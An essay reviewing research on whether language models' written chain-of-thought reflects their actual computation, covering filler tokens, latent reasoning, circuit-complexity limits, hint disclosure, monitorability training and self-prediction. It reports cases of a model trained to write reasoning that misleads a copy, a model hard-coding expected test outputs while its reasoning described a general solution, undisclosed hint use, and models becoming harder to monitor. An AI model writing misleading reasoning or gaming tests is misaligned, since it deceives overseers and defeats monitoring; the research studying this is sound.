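Some larger models now benefit from filler without special training. In *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026) tested 13 models on arithmetic problems with five to seven nested operations and on multiplications of four-digit numbers. The models had to answer either immediately or after a count from 1 to 100. The table shows results for six of the models.

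| Model | Nested arithmetic, no filler → filler | Multiplication, no filler → filler |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 45.8% → 57.0% | 71.8% → 81.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 31.5% → 40.2% | 61.0% → 65.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 51.0% → 61.7% | 96.0% → 97.0% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 34.5% → 32.7% | 70.6% → 77.9% |
| GLM-5 | 11.9% → 13.4% | 42.2% → 39.2% |
| Qwen3-235B | 11.0% → 9.7% | 69.6% → 69.2% |

Claude Opus 4.6 gained 30 points on nested arithmetic with filler, but the researchers could not insert the count into its reply, and they warn of selection effects. GPT-5.5 scored above 98% on both tasks without filler, so these problems are too easy to show much about newer models. Where filler helped, the gains were much smaller than those from written reasoning on the same problems.

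Filler is also a less neutral control than it looks. Lists of animals or colours cut Qwen3.5-397B's multiplication score from about 90% to near zero, because the model stopped giving short answers. In one test on Qwen3-235B, Baherwani and colleagues prevented the filler tokens from using information from the question, and the filler still helped. The model can't have been working on the problem at those tokens, so the benefit must have come from something else, perhaps a shift in the answer's position or in the model's attention.

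In other cases, models do work on the problem while processing filler. Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026), in *Reading Between the Dots*, found that filler raised DeepSeek V3's score on small systems of equations from 31% to 61%, and Kimi K2's from 18% to 36%. Filler placed before the question did not help. When DeepSeek V3 had to add the atomic numbers of two elements, the researchers could read the first number from its activations at the early filler dots and the second at later ones. The sum appeared just before the answer. When the model answered wrongly, both numbers were usually still there but the sum was missing.

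To test whether the model used this information, the researchers replaced the activations at the dots in one question with those from another. For example, one question might ask for Mozart's age at death plus 93, and the other might add 93 to a different fact. After the swap, the answer to the question that supplied the activations rose from about 96th to 11th in the model's ranking of possible outputs, and the model gave that answer 13% of the time. The activations at the dots therefore affected the model's answer, even though the dots had no meaning as text.

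Written reasoning may still work differently from dots. When Brauer and colleagues compared the two on the equations, they found that with dots, the model spread the calculation it would normally do at the answer position across many positions. With written reasoning, each intermediate value appeared in the activations just before the model wrote it down.

Filler can help outside arithmetic too. *Expanding Computation Spaces of LLMs at Inference Time* (2025) reports gains of up to 12.4 percentage points on general knowledge and science questions, mostly in smaller models, although too many filler tokens severely harmed three of the four models. In *Reasoning or Rambling?* (2025), models tried to persuade others of an answer. Their persuasiveness score was 65.8% with their own reasoning and 62.3% when filler of equal length replaced it. Repeating the conclusion scored higher than either, at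 70.9%, but reasoning borrowed from another model did substantially worse than the model's own. On such a task, relevant but conflicting words can do more harm than irrelevant ones, which may do little.

### Right answers after irrelevant steps

Another way to test whether the meaning of the reasoning matters is to train a model on reasoning that belongs to other problems. Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) did this in *Beyond Semantics*, using mazes on a 30 × 30 grid. They trained small models to write a log of a standard search algorithm, listing each square the algorithm considered, and then a path to the goal. A program replayed each log and rejected it if, for example, the search went through a wall or the log led to a different path from the one the model gave.

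Models trained on paths alone solved 10.0% of new mazes. Those trained with correct logs solved 79.9%, and those trained with logs from unrelated mazes solved 83.3%, although none of the logs they wrote were valid. Writing a log helped, but the log did not have to describe a search of the maze being solved. Even the models trained on correct logs sometimes solved a maze after writing an invalid log. In a separate test of difficulty, the share of correct paths that had valid logs fell from 87.9% on mazes like those in training to 51.8% on the hardest.

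Reinforcement learning did not reliably make the logs more accurate. It raised one model's success rate from 56.2% to 89.1%, while the share of its correct paths that had valid logs fell from 81.1% to 43.4%. In another model, both figures rose. This matters for reasoning models because their training also usually rewards the answer and ignores the steps.

The study of synthetic word problems by Puduppully and colleagues, published in September 2026, gives a different result. Its checking program counted a reasoning text as valid only if the text met four conditions:

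- Every quantity it used had been defined earlier.
- Each step used exactly the quantities the problem required.
- The arithmetic was right.
- The last step defined the quantity in the question.

The researchers trained models on problems with up to 15 operations. The table shows the models' accuracy after training on different kinds of text. Always answering 0 would score about 15%, because each answer is a remainder after division by 23.

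| Training text | Up to 15 operations | Exactly 15 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct steps | 100.0% | 98.8% | 83.3% |
| First 30% of the sentences scrambled | 98.6% | 74.9% | 43.5% |
| Steps from another problem with equally many operations | 81.4% | 19.2% | 16.1% |
| No steps | 87.6% | 24.7% | 18.0% |

The 81.4% doesn't support the extra-computation view, because a model that wrote no steps at all scored 87.6%. Most of the problems in that column are short, and the model could solve them without help. On problems with exactly 15 operations, irrelevant steps didn't help, and correct steps brought the score close to 100%. The two kinds of text contained the same number of operations, so the difference must come mainly from the content.

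Puduppully and colleagues suggest that unfamiliar mazes change the layout within a fixed grid, while harder word problems need a longer series of dependent calculations. This difference might explain why irrelevant text helped in one study and not in the other, but neither study tests that explanation directly.

Correct training steps did not guarantee valid reasoning, however. Among correct answers from the model trained on them, the share with invalid reasoning was 0.5% at 15 operations, 7.5% at 20 and 31.6% (750 of 2,376) at 23. In 352 of those 750 answers, the program could not parse the text, and in another 377, a step used the wrong quantity. Most of the wrong-quantity errors could not affect the answer, because the wrong quantity happened to lead to the right value (234 cases) or the model later multiplied the wrong value by zero (119 cases).

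These 750 texts therefore can't all be counted as cases in which the model ignored what it wrote. If two quantities both equal 21 and the model uses the wrong one, the text fails the check, but the model may still have used the 21 to reach its answer. Invalid reasoning is a poor explanation of why an answer is correct, but it can still be part of what led the model to that answer.

### Is the text only a surface?

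Wang (2026), in *LLM Reasoning Is Latent, Not the Chain of Thought*, compares three explanations for why reasoning helps. The first is that the written text itself improves the answers, the second is that any extra computation would help as much, and the third is that the reasoning takes place in the activations and the text reveals only part of it. Wang argues that researchers should assume the third by default, because the written reasoning leaves out influences on the answer, probes can sometimes read an answer from the activations before the text states it, and changing activations can improve reasoning without any written steps. The amount of computation alone would not explain why particular activations matter so much.

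Wang concedes that the written steps are part of the reasoning in systems whose answers have to depend on them, for instance because a separate program executes the steps or because they determine which documents the system retrieves. Wang also accepts that extra computation may be the best explanation on tasks that mainly require searching through many possibilities.

The paper's experiments follow this division. With resource use matched, methods that changed activations did best on school math, by 1.9 points. Methods that changed the text did best when a written plan controlled retrieval, by 2.3 points, and extra computation did best on harder math problems, by 3.4 points. Programming had no clear winner. These margins are small, and which method improved accuracy most doesn't necessarily show where a model's ordinary reasoning takes place.

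Treating text and activations as rivals is also a problem, because text can affect an answer only through the activations that the model computes from it. Wang found that, on school math, damaging selected activations while keeping the text did more harm than damaging the text while keeping those activations. But if the activations already contain what the model took from the text, keeping them also preserves the text's influence. The experiment shows that the activations matter, which we would also expect if the text influenced the answer.

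Some models reason without words. *Thinking Without Words* (2026) trains models to use abstract tokens that are not natural language. Other methods feed continuous vectors (lists of numbers) back into the model instead of tokens. In *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought* (2026), Li, Bai and colleagues replaced one of six such vectors with zeros. This changed 10–20% or more of several models' answers to school math problems, but usually less than 10% of answers to common-sense questions. Evidently, models can hold intermediate results in something other than words. The number of steps stayed the same, so the amount of computation can't explain the changed answers, though some may have changed because zeros are an unusual input.

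### More tokens, same content

If extra computation were the main benefit, a longer version of the same reasoning should usually do better. *Does Verbose Chain-of-Thought Really Help?* tests this by having 25 models answer the same questions many times. It then pairs attempts by the same model that follow the same plan, one at least 1.5 times as long as the other.

On a set of math problems, longer attempts were right 0.5 percentage points less often than shorter ones in 13 independently trained reasoning models, but 1.9 points more often in five models trained on DeepSeek-R1's output. Where length helped, the extra text tended to contain checks of the working. Restating or elaborating a step made no difference.

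This is good evidence that padding an adequate solution doesn't help, but even the shorter attempts may have given the models all the computation they needed. A second experiment in the same paper partly addresses this by replacing the numbers in the reasoning with placeholders, so the model had to calculate them again. More detailed prose then helped more, and filler of the same length gave none of that benefit.

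The earlier experiments with corrupted steps also show that content can influence an answer, because swapping a digit changes a text's meaning but hardly changes its length.

### What would separate the explanations?

Wang proposes comparing six conditions on the same problems:

- the model's ordinary reasoning
- a change to relevant content in the text
- text of the same length without that content
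- a targeted change to the activations
- an equally large but irrelevant change to the activations
- extra computation alone.

If extra computation recovers most of the benefit, the words are probably unnecessary. If relevant text helps and irrelevant text of the same length can't replace it, the text contributes to the answer. If a targeted change to the activations has an effect that an irrelevant change lacks, those activations matter, but the text could still have a role, for the reason already given. The researchers would also have to record whether the relevant words come before or after the answer settles.

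Filler alone is not a sufficient control. Dots supplied in advance add positions, but they don't feed results from the model's last layer back into its first, as tokens the model writes itself do, so they can't support as long a series of dependent steps. If dots do worse than real reasoning, the cause may be the lack of this feedback rather than the lack of meaningful words. The experiment with steps from other problems is a better control in this respect, because the model wrote those steps itself.

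### Text that readers misjudge

The tokens may also carry information the model needs, but not the information we get from reading them. *State over Tokens* (Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues, 2025) compares a model to a person who is solving a problem on a whiteboard and whose memory resets every ten seconds. Between resets, the person can read the board and add one word. They would write what they needed to continue, perhaps in a private code, and leave out most of their thinking.

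The analogy is imperfect because a model, unlike the person at the whiteboard, recomputes or stores its activations for all the earlier text. The experiments with dots show that these activations can include results the model never wrote.

Levy and colleagues illustrate a private code with the Catalan numbers, a sequence that begins 1, 1, 2, 5, 14, 42. A program could write 11, 11, 12, 15, 24, 52 instead, adding 10 whenever it wrote a number and subtracting 10 whenever it read one. Every written number would look wrong, but "correcting" any of them, such as changing 15 to 5, would make the calculation fail. Paraphrasing the words around the numbers would not reveal the code, because the numbers would stay the same.

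This example is hypothetical, but Baherwani and colleagues produced something similar through training. They rewarded Qwen3-235B for answering correctly after writing reasoning that would mislead an untrained copy. It learned to state the right answer early, write "wait" or "however", and then argue for a wrong one. The cue word led the trained model to return to its first answer, while the untrained copy followed the argument to the wrong conclusion.

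More complicated codes did not emerge. In another experiment, the researchers gave the same model two questions and rewarded it in ways that might have led it to hide work on the second inside its reasoning about the first, but it found other ways to earn the reward. In one version, deleting the reasoning about the first question lowered accuracy on the second from 96.5% to 94.4%. Putting a single random token in its place restored the score, which suggests that the drop did not come from losing hidden work.

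## When does a model need to write its reasoning down?

If a model can't reliably reach an answer without writing, its text must help produce that answer. Researchers can test this on individual questions by cutting or replacing the text. Computer scientists have also used mathematics to work out which problems a Transformer can solve before it writes anything.

### Operations that have to wait for each other

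A Transformer passes its activations through a fixed number of layers to produce each token. Within a layer it can do a huge number of operations in parallel, but each layer needs the output of the one before. A longer problem gives the model more positions to process in parallel but no extra layers, so the number of operations it can do one after another before its next token stays the same.

Suppose a model has to square a number five times, starting with 3 and keeping only the remainder after division by 101 each time. The results are 9, 81, 97, 16 and 54, and each squaring depends on the previous result. If the model can fit only three squarings into one pass through its layers, it reaches 97 and has to guess the final answer. If it writes down 97, the next pass can continue from there to 54.

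Some problems allow shortcuts. To find where five cups end up after 1,000 shuffles, a model could combine the shuffles in pairs, then combine the 500 results in pairs, and so on, finishing in ten rounds. Doubling the number of shuffles adds only one round, but a model with a fixed number of layers will still eventually have too few.

Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) turned this idea into theorems in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*. They considered Transformers that have the same number of layers for any input length n and round every number to a fixed precision after each operation.

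| Written steps | Problems that such a Transformer can solve |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in a class called AC⁰ |
| About log n | Still only problems in AC⁰ |
| About T(n), for any polynomial T | At least every problem that a circuit of T(n) logic gates can solve |

AC⁰ contains the problems that AND, OR and NOT gates can solve in a fixed number of layers, with a number of gates that grows only polynomially with the input's length. These circuits can't determine whether a long string of 0s and 1s contains an even number of 1s. But a Transformer that writes enough steps can solve any problem that an ordinary program can solve in polynomial time.

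In the proof of the last row, the model writes the value of one gate at each step. It looks up the two values that the next gate needs, in the prompt or in its own text, and computes the result. Each step takes only a few layers because later steps can read the written values as input. The second row holds because so few tokens can form only a limited number of texts. Ten tokens that can each be 0 or 1 form 1,024 texts, and a circuit can try all of them in parallel.

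Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, reached a similar conclusion under somewhat different assumptions. Written steps add little if their number grows like log n, but they add real power on sequential problems if it grows in proportion to n. A couple of written sentences are therefore not enough for a long sequential problem.

Li and colleagues also trained small Transformers to track five objects through a list of shuffles. Without writing, the models mostly scored about 20%, the same as guessing. Models that wrote the position after each shuffle did well. A third group learned to predict the same intermediate positions during training but could not read them back as input, and it also failed. This control shows that the benefit came from feeding the results back into the model, not just from more detailed teaching.

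The theorems show that suitable Transformers exist, possibly with different settings for each input length, but not that training will find them. For shuffles, the proof that a model needs to write assumes fixed precision. If precision can grow with log n, the result depends on a widely believed but unproved assumption about circuits. The theorems also don't establish how long a problem must be before a particular model has to write.

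Even when a model needs to write its reasoning down, doing so can fall short. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) reports that twelve models fell below 50% accuracy on tasks of this kind after between 19 and 31 steps, even with a chain of thought. On one shuffling test, the models scored 17–42% with written reasoning and 76–94% when they could use software tools. The study predates GPT-6 Astra, so newer models may get further.

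### Hints that take work to use

If a model has to write in order to use a hint, its text should reveal the hint. The two models that Chen and colleagues tested mentioned using simple hints only 25% and 39% of the time. In *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025), Deng and colleagues at METR, an organisation that tests AI models, made the hints complex enough that models had to work through them in writing. For instance, a hint might contain a long calculation whose result points to C, instead of stating that the answer is C. When models used these complex hints, their reasoning almost always showed it.

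This result follows partly from the design, since a model that writes out the calculation can hardly hide that it is using it. But it still shows that the low disclosure rates for simple hints don't carry over to influences that take written work. METR suggests thinking of a chain of thought more as a scratchpad for tasks that need memory or planning than as a story about the model's reasoning.

But many influences, such as a professor's opinion or a general leaning towards "no", can affect an answer without any calculation, however hard the question is. In its summary of the experiments by Chen and colleagues, Anthropic reports that models disclosed simple hints less often on harder questions. This doesn't contradict METR's finding, which concerns how hard the hint is to use, not how hard the question is. A hard question gives a model more reason to rely on a hint, but the model still doesn't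 need to write about a simple one.

Newer models show a similar contrast. In *CoT monitoring still only breaks on simple tasks*, with a simple hint, GPT-5.5 gave the suggested answer without disclosing the hint 38 percentage points more often than it gave that answer with no hint. The difference was 3 points for gpt-oss-120b. The models hardly followed complex hints, so this experiment provides little evidence about whether they would have disclosed them.

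### What current models can do without writing

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tests how well models solve math problems without writing out their reasoning. The problems are rated by how long they would take a student who is good at math competitions. According to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take such a student about 40 minutes. Earlier models had managed at most about 6 minutes. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), AISI presents this improvement as one of several changes that make models harder to oversee.

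These times are estimates of difficulty, not counts of dependent steps. A student may spend most of the 40 minutes trying methods that fail, while a model may recognise the right method at once. The increase is still large, so tests on models from 2023 or even 2025 are a poor guide to which tasks need written reasoning now.

Better pretraining seems to be one cause. During pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token in a large amount of text. Perplexity measures how uncertain the model is about that token. A perplexity of 8 means it is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing between eight equally likely tokens. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that lower perplexity and some changes of architecture improve performance without written reasoning. draganover's *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought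 monitorability* (2026), which collects evidence from several sources, also reports a strong correlation between lower perplexity and better performance without written reasoning.

A correlation across models doesn't show which part of better pretraining helps. Models with lower perplexity often have more training text and more layers, and either could let them work out more before they write.

A model's architecture can raise this limit directly. GPT-6 Astra is reportedly a looped Transformer, which runs its activations through some of the same layers more than once before producing a token. Each loop adds sequential operations without adding text. According to the Chinese article *万字详解GPT-6 Astra*, from 华尔街见闻, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said the computational depth of current frontier models, including Astra, is within a factor of two of GPT-4's.

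That makes it unlikely that Astra runs a very long chain of hidden sequential steps behind each token, but it doesn't rule out a substantial effect. When a model can combine operations in pairs, as with the shuffles, each extra round doubles the length of the problems it can handle. A modest increase in depth might therefore matter a lot on some tasks and very little on others.

The same article includes a translation of Raschka (2026), *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers, and Hidden Reasoning*. Raschka argues that stronger models write shorter reasoning because they make fewer mistakes and backtrack less, not because of looping. This is a reasonable explanation of why models write less, but it doesn't explain why Astra can solve much harder problems when it writes nothing.

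### Why a task can stop needing written work

Whether a task needs written reasoning depends on the model as well as the task. Let s be the number of dependent steps in the method a model uses, and k the number of those steps it can do in one pass. In a simplified picture where every step takes the same effort:

Intermediate results the model must write ≥ ⌈s/k⌉ − 1

Here ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. If a method takes 12 steps and the model can do five in a pass, it needs three passes and has to write at least two intermediate results. A later model that can do all 12 steps in one pass doesn't have to write any for the same task.

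More layers or loops raise k. Training can also lower s by teaching the model a shorter method. For example, a model that has learned that 12 × 12 is 144 doesn't need to add twelve 12s. Better pretraining could raise k or lower s, and we can't tell which from the correlation with perplexity.

Developers can also use a smaller model and have it write out more reasoning. *Monitoring Monitorability*, another OpenAI study, found that such a model can match the performance of a larger one that writes less.

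This also affects how we read METR's experiment. A hint is complex only for models that can't use it without writing out their reasoning, so researchers have to retest each hint on every new model. A hint that required written reasoning in 2025 might be simple for GPT-6 Astra.

If a model performs well without writing out its reasoning, it doesn't need the text on those problems, but its answers may still depend on the text when it does write. If the assumptions behind the theorems hold, a model with any fixed number of layers will still need to write out its reasoning for some sufficiently long problems.

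### Children who talk to themselves

Young children often talk to themselves while they play or work, which psychologists call private speech. Jean Piaget saw it as a sign of immaturity that disappears as children learn to take account of a listener. Lev Vygotsky argued in *Thinking and Speech* (1934) that children use it to guide what they are doing, and that it later becomes silent inner speech.

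Vygotsky described a boy of five and a half who was drawing a streetcar when his pencil broke. The boy muttered "It's broken", took out watercolours and painted a streetcar damaged in an accident. Vygotsky thought the words had changed the picture. But the broken pencil could have prompted the words and also given the boy the idea for the picture directly.

Vygotsky also found that children talked to themselves nearly twice as much when he put obstacles in their way, for instance by not giving them a pencil they needed. *Private Speech: Four Studies and a Review of Theories* (Kohlberg, Yaeger and Hjertholm, 1968) found that such private speech rises and then falls with age, and peaks earlier in brighter children. This fits the idea that children talk aloud when a task is hard for them and stop once they no longer need to.

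More difficulty doesn't always mean more talk, though. Fernyhough and Fradley (2005), in *Private speech on an executive task*, studied 46 children aged five and six on the Tower of London, a puzzle about moving coloured balls between pegs. The children talked to themselves most on problems of middling difficulty. On the hardest ones, they may have had no plan to talk through. Because talking depends on difficulty, children who talk a lot may be the ones who are struggling, which makes it hard to judge the benefit of private speech by comparing them with children who don't.

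Lidstone, Meins and Fernyhough (2010) tested the benefit more directly in *The roles of private speech and inner speech in planning during middle childhood*. Children aged seven to ten did the Tower of London while either repeating a word, which interferes with private and inner speech, or doing a second task that did not involve words. Repeating the word made no difference in the first experiment, but it lowered performance in the second, where the children had to plan ahead before moving anything. On problems of intermediate difficulty, it did more harm to the performance of children who normally talked to themselves more. Children therefore seem to benefit from self-directed speech when they have to plan, but can do without it otherwise.

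Models resemble children in that tasks that are hard at first can later be done without visible working, but the resemblance is weaker in what replaces that working. A child who has stopped talking aloud may still go through the same steps in inner speech, which a model that answers at once can't do. The model's unwritten processing is closer to the practised steps that Ericsson and Simon thought become automatic. Also, a child makes this change through practice, whereas in models it happens from one version to the next, mainly through new training and design.

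### Rewarding reasoning that predicts the answer

Training may strengthen the link between a model's written reasoning and its answers. Anthropic tried this indirectly by training a model on harder tasks, hoping it would use its reasoning more and so disclose hints more often. Disclosure rose at first, then levelled off at 28% on one set of questions and 20% on another.

Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, reward the link itself. The model writes several chains of thought for the same prompt, each followed by an output. For each output, the researchers compare its probability after its own reasoning with its average probability after all the reasoning texts in the group:

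Reward = [log p(output after its own reasoning) − log(average p(output after each reasoning text))] / length of output

Suppose there are two reasoning texts and a one-token output, which has a probability of 0.9 after its own reasoning and 0.1 after the other text. The average is 0.5, so the reward is log(0.9/0.5), or about 0.59. If the probability were 0.9 after both texts, the reward would be 0, because the output would be equally likely whichever text the model had written.

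This is close to a causal test, since it keeps the prompt the same and swaps the reasoning. But it misses the influence of reasoning when every text leads to the same output. If every attempt at the cafeteria problem correctly works out 9, for example, the reward is near zero even if the model needed those calculations. The test can also reward a text that only states an answer the model had already reached. Anwar and colleagues checked for this by removing copied answers from the reasoning, and the texts remained almost as useful for predicting the model's behaviour.

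Another rule penalises the model for changing which outputs follow a given text, which discourages it from giving words a new private meaning.

To see whether the reasoning had more effect on the answer, the researchers cut it off at successive points and had the model continue from each. They counted the texts in which at least one passage changed the probability of the final answer by more than 0.10.

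| Model and questions | Texts with such a passage, before → after training | Average sentences, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 120B, science | 41.9% → 45.5% | 71 → 115 |
| The same model after training to reason briefly, science | 37.4% → 41.9% | 24 → 35 |
| GPT-OSS 20B, ethical judgements | 15% → 18% | 33 → 61 |
| GPT-OSS 20B, ethical judgements with a suggested answer | 24% → 32% | 35 → 78 |

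All four figures rose after training, but the uncertainty ranges overlap in every case. In the last row, for example, the 95% interval was 16–33% before training and 23–41% afterwards. The texts also became longer, which gave them more chances to contain an influential passage. In a summary of the paper, Bakker and Anwar (2026) say the training makes reasoning more relevant to the final answer. These results suggest this but are too uncertain to establish it.

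A programming experiment provides stronger evidence. Anwar and colleagues started with a small model that had learned to cheat by writing programs that passed the visible tests but failed the hidden ones. Its reasoning often described a general solution while its program hard-coded the expected results. After the new training, the share of programs that passed the hidden tests rose from 11.2% to 48.6%, and the reasoning more often described what the program did. The researchers then had one version of the model write programs from the other version's reasoning. Most of the improvement came from the new reasoning, which the original model could already turn into correct programs, so the training clearly improved the programs mostly through the written reasoning.

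On tests with harmful requests, however, the measured influence of the reasoning did not increase, even though the reasoning became more useful for predicting whether the model would comply. Anwar and colleagues also leave open whether the gains would last through further training, particularly as models get better at solving problems without writing out their reasoning.

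## Which human experimental designs carry over to models?

Researchers can adapt most human experiments on self-reports to language models. Some designs work better on models, because researchers can restart a model, copy it and edit what it writes. Others are harder to interpret, partly because models learned to explain themselves from human writing.

| Human design | Model version | What it can establish | Main threat to validity |
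|---|---|---|---|
| Silent control | Compare answers with and without written reasoning | Whether writing changes performance on a task | A model that answers at once can't store intermediate results in text, while a silent person can still think in steps |
| Planted cause | Add a hint, check that it changes the answer, then look for it in the reasoning | Whether the text leaves out a known influence | Models may treat planted hints differently from ordinary influences |
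| Outside observer | Train a second model on the same records of the first model's behaviour and compare their predictions | Whether a model has information about itself that the records lack | The second model may do worse only because it is a different kind of model |
| Second task | Give the model extra work while it solves a problem | Whether the two tasks interfere with each other | Extra text can lower performance even if it adds no work |
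| Recognition test | Show the model possible answers, including some it never gave, and have it rate them | Whether it can use knowledge that its own answer did not express | Seeing the right answer may help the model work it out afresh |
| Mismatch as a predictor of learning | Find wrong answers where a probe detects the right one, then train the model | Whether such problems are learned faster | They may just be easier problems |
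| Repeated observation during learning | Run the same tests on versions of a model saved at different points in training | Whether knowledge appears in the activations before it appears in answers or text | Each version gets different problems wrong |

### Repeating, resetting and editing

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues used exact repetition in *Would this change your answer?* (2026). They built a program that collects 30 answers to the same prompt, looks for odd behaviour, and then edits the prompt to find the cause. In one case, Gemma 3 27B was asked to explain code containing a function called randomNum(max, min). In 26 of 30 answers, it wrongly gave the range of randomNum(10, 2) as 2 to 9 instead of 2 to 11. After the program renamed the two inputs "a" and "b", which does not affect the calculation, the error appeared in only one of 30 answers, so the original names had evidently contributed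 to it.

A psychologist would have to show the two versions to different people. Still, 60 answers from Gemma are evidence only about Gemma, just as 60 tests of one child would be evidence only about that child. Researchers have to repeat the experiment on other models, and those trained on similar text are not fully independent of each other.

Access to activations is a less certain advantage. Karvonen and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.8 to predict which edits would change another model's behaviour. Its AUC was 0.814 with only the conversation, and 0.808 to 0.812 with three tools that describe activations in words. One tool's descriptions often mentioned both the edited feature and the behaviour, but almost never a causal link between them. Claude could only read the activations in this test, not change them, so the result doesn't count against experiments that change them.

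### Does a model know itself better than an outsider does?

Nisbett and Wilson counted correct self-reports as self-knowledge only if they were more accurate than an outsider's guesses. To make this comparison for a language model, researchers can use a second model as the outsider and train it on thousands of records of the first model's behaviour.

In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) asked models to predict properties of their own answers to hypothetical prompts, such as the second character or whether a number would be even. The models had to reply without writing any reasoning. The researchers trained both the model being predicted and a second model on records of the first model's behaviour. On new sets of questions, Llama 3.1 70B predicted itself correctly 48.5% of the time, while GPT-4o predicted Llama correctly 31.8% of the time. With the roles reversed, GPT-4o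 scored 49.4% on itself and Llama scored 36.6% on GPT-4o. Because each model predicted itself better than the other model did, a difference in general ability can't explain the advantage.

The researchers then changed GPT-4o's behaviour by training it on 1,000 answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, without any questions about itself. On prompts where its behaviour had changed, its predictions matched the new behaviour 35.4% of the time and the old behaviour 21.7% of the time. This suggests GPT-4o was not just remembering its earlier records.

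Binder and colleagues suggest that a model may work out its answer internally and then report the answer's second character. This would explain why the models failed to predict properties of longer outputs, such as the sentiment of a movie review they would write. It would also mean that a model can predict its answer without being able to identify what caused it. Llama was no better than GPT-4o at predicting whether a hint or a follow-up such as "Are you sure?" would change Llama's answer. Llama was right 74.5% of the time, and GPT-4o was right 76.5% of the time.

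Song and colleagues (2025) explain the advantage on short answers differently. According to *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), they argue that models predict similar models better than dissimilar ones, and that every model is most similar to itself. They tested models' judgements about language, such as whether a sentence is grammatical. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a model's judgements matched its own probabilities no better than they matched other models' probabilities. A fairer comparison model for Llama would therefore be a close relative, such as one with the same design and training data but a different random starting point.

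Karvonen and colleagues repeated the comparison on questions about causes. They trained Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B to predict whether a given edit to a prompt would change a model's behaviour, using 23,944 examples about each model. Neither model predicted itself better than the other model did. This conflicts with *Training language models to explain their own computations* (2026), by Belinda Li and colleagues, who found that the same two models had an advantage in predicting themselves when the edit removed a hint. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that this advantage may be fragile, or that a wider range of behaviour may require more training before any private information can help.

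Most people who ask a model about itself have not trained it to answer such questions. Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, tested 12 models without this training on nine sets of behaviour, including giving in to a user's objections and lying under pressure. Each model predicted how often it would show each behaviour under different conditions. The table shows the average correlation between predicted and actual rates.

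| What the predictor received | Model predicting itself | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| A description of the situation | 0.04 | 0.16 when the same model predicted AI agents in general |
| The model's behaviour in other conditions | 0.19 | 0.28 for Claude Sonnet 4 with the same records |
| The exact test questions | 0.24 | 0.28 when the same model predicted AI agents in general |

More information improved the predictions, but asking a model about itself did not help. It mainly made the answers more flattering, since models predicted less harmful behaviour for themselves than for AI agents in general. Most models behaved alike on some of the tests, so those tests could hardly have revealed self-knowledge. Models differed more in the tests with long interactions, but there the predictors received only the opening situation.

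The most favourable result comes from *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), which used a different method. Models explained their behaviour, and other models used the explanations to predict the first models' behaviour in related cases. A model's own explanations helped these predictions more than explanations from other model families, even stronger ones. This was also true of the Gemma 3 models, which don't reason first and so lacked the advantage that reasoning models might have had from referring to their own chains of thought. Song and colleagues' objection still applies, because the models used for comparison came from different families.

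The outsider also needs to see the same text as the model. In *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, Comșa and Shanahan (2025) discuss a case in which Gemini correctly reported that its temperature, a setting that controls randomness, was low. They count this as a minimal form of introspection because the setting had affected the text from which Gemini inferred it. *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025) sets a higher standard, under which a model must do better than another model that sees the same prompt and output. This standard is more useful for chains of thought because anyone can read the written reasoning, so a model's later explanation adds something only if it improves on what a reader could work out from that text.

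### Giving a model two tasks at once

The word-recall experiment with children used a second task to measure mental effort. A model can access every word in its prompt, so a list of words to remember doesn't burden it in the same way. But two tasks might still interfere with each other inside the model.

Emura and Sugawara (2026), in *A Dual-Task Paradigm to Investigate Sentence Comprehension Strategies in Language Models*, mixed sums into sentences word by word, as in "The 5 cocktail + blended 6 the = bartender". They asked seven models whether the bartender had blended the cocktail, to test whether the models followed the grammar or assumed the more plausible meaning. In one condition the models had to solve the sums first, and in another they could ignore them. Solving the sums made GPT-4o, o3-mini and o4-mini misread implausible sentences more often on most sentence types. For the other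 four models, sums they could ignore generally impaired comprehension about as much as sums they had to solve, so without this control the effect of cluttered text would have been mistaken for the effect of mental effort.

Models can also reduce a load like this by writing down the results of the sums. In *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models*, Dai and Fan (2026) chose a main task on which notes help less, counting a long row of identical symbols. A note made halfway through is hard to connect to a place in the row because the symbols look the same. Across 77 models that could run with or without reasoning, reasoning did not change the median length they could count.

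They then gave two models a second task before the row. As controls, they used text of similar length with either a reading question or a puzzle with its answer printed. They ran each condition five times.

| Second task | Claude Sonnet 5 | Gemini 3.7 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Following a chain of pointers | Counted 67% as far as with no second task | No drop beyond the controls |
| Applying a rule to a grid | Counted 89% as far, but solved only 65% of the grids | Counted 81% as far, against 91% with a control |

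With the controls, counting stayed at 90% to 103% of its usual length. The drop for Claude Sonnet 5 with the pointer chain is the clearest sign of interference. The drop for Gemini 3.7 Flash was not reliably larger than with the control. Another task seemed to reduce counting by 36% and 28% in single runs, but this effect did not replicate across five runs. Claude's grid result also shows why researchers should score both tasks, since a model may maintain its performance on one by doing worse on the other.

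Neither study tests what the word-recall experiment tested. To do that, researchers would have to add a second task both to problems where a probe and the model's answer disagree and to equally hard problems where they agree. If the second task hurt performance more on the problems where they disagree, this would suggest that those problems involve extra processing, though not necessarily two competing answers.

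### Watching a model learn

Developers save versions of a model, called checkpoints, during training. Researchers can give every checkpoint the same test, whereas a child who takes a test repeatedly may learn from it.

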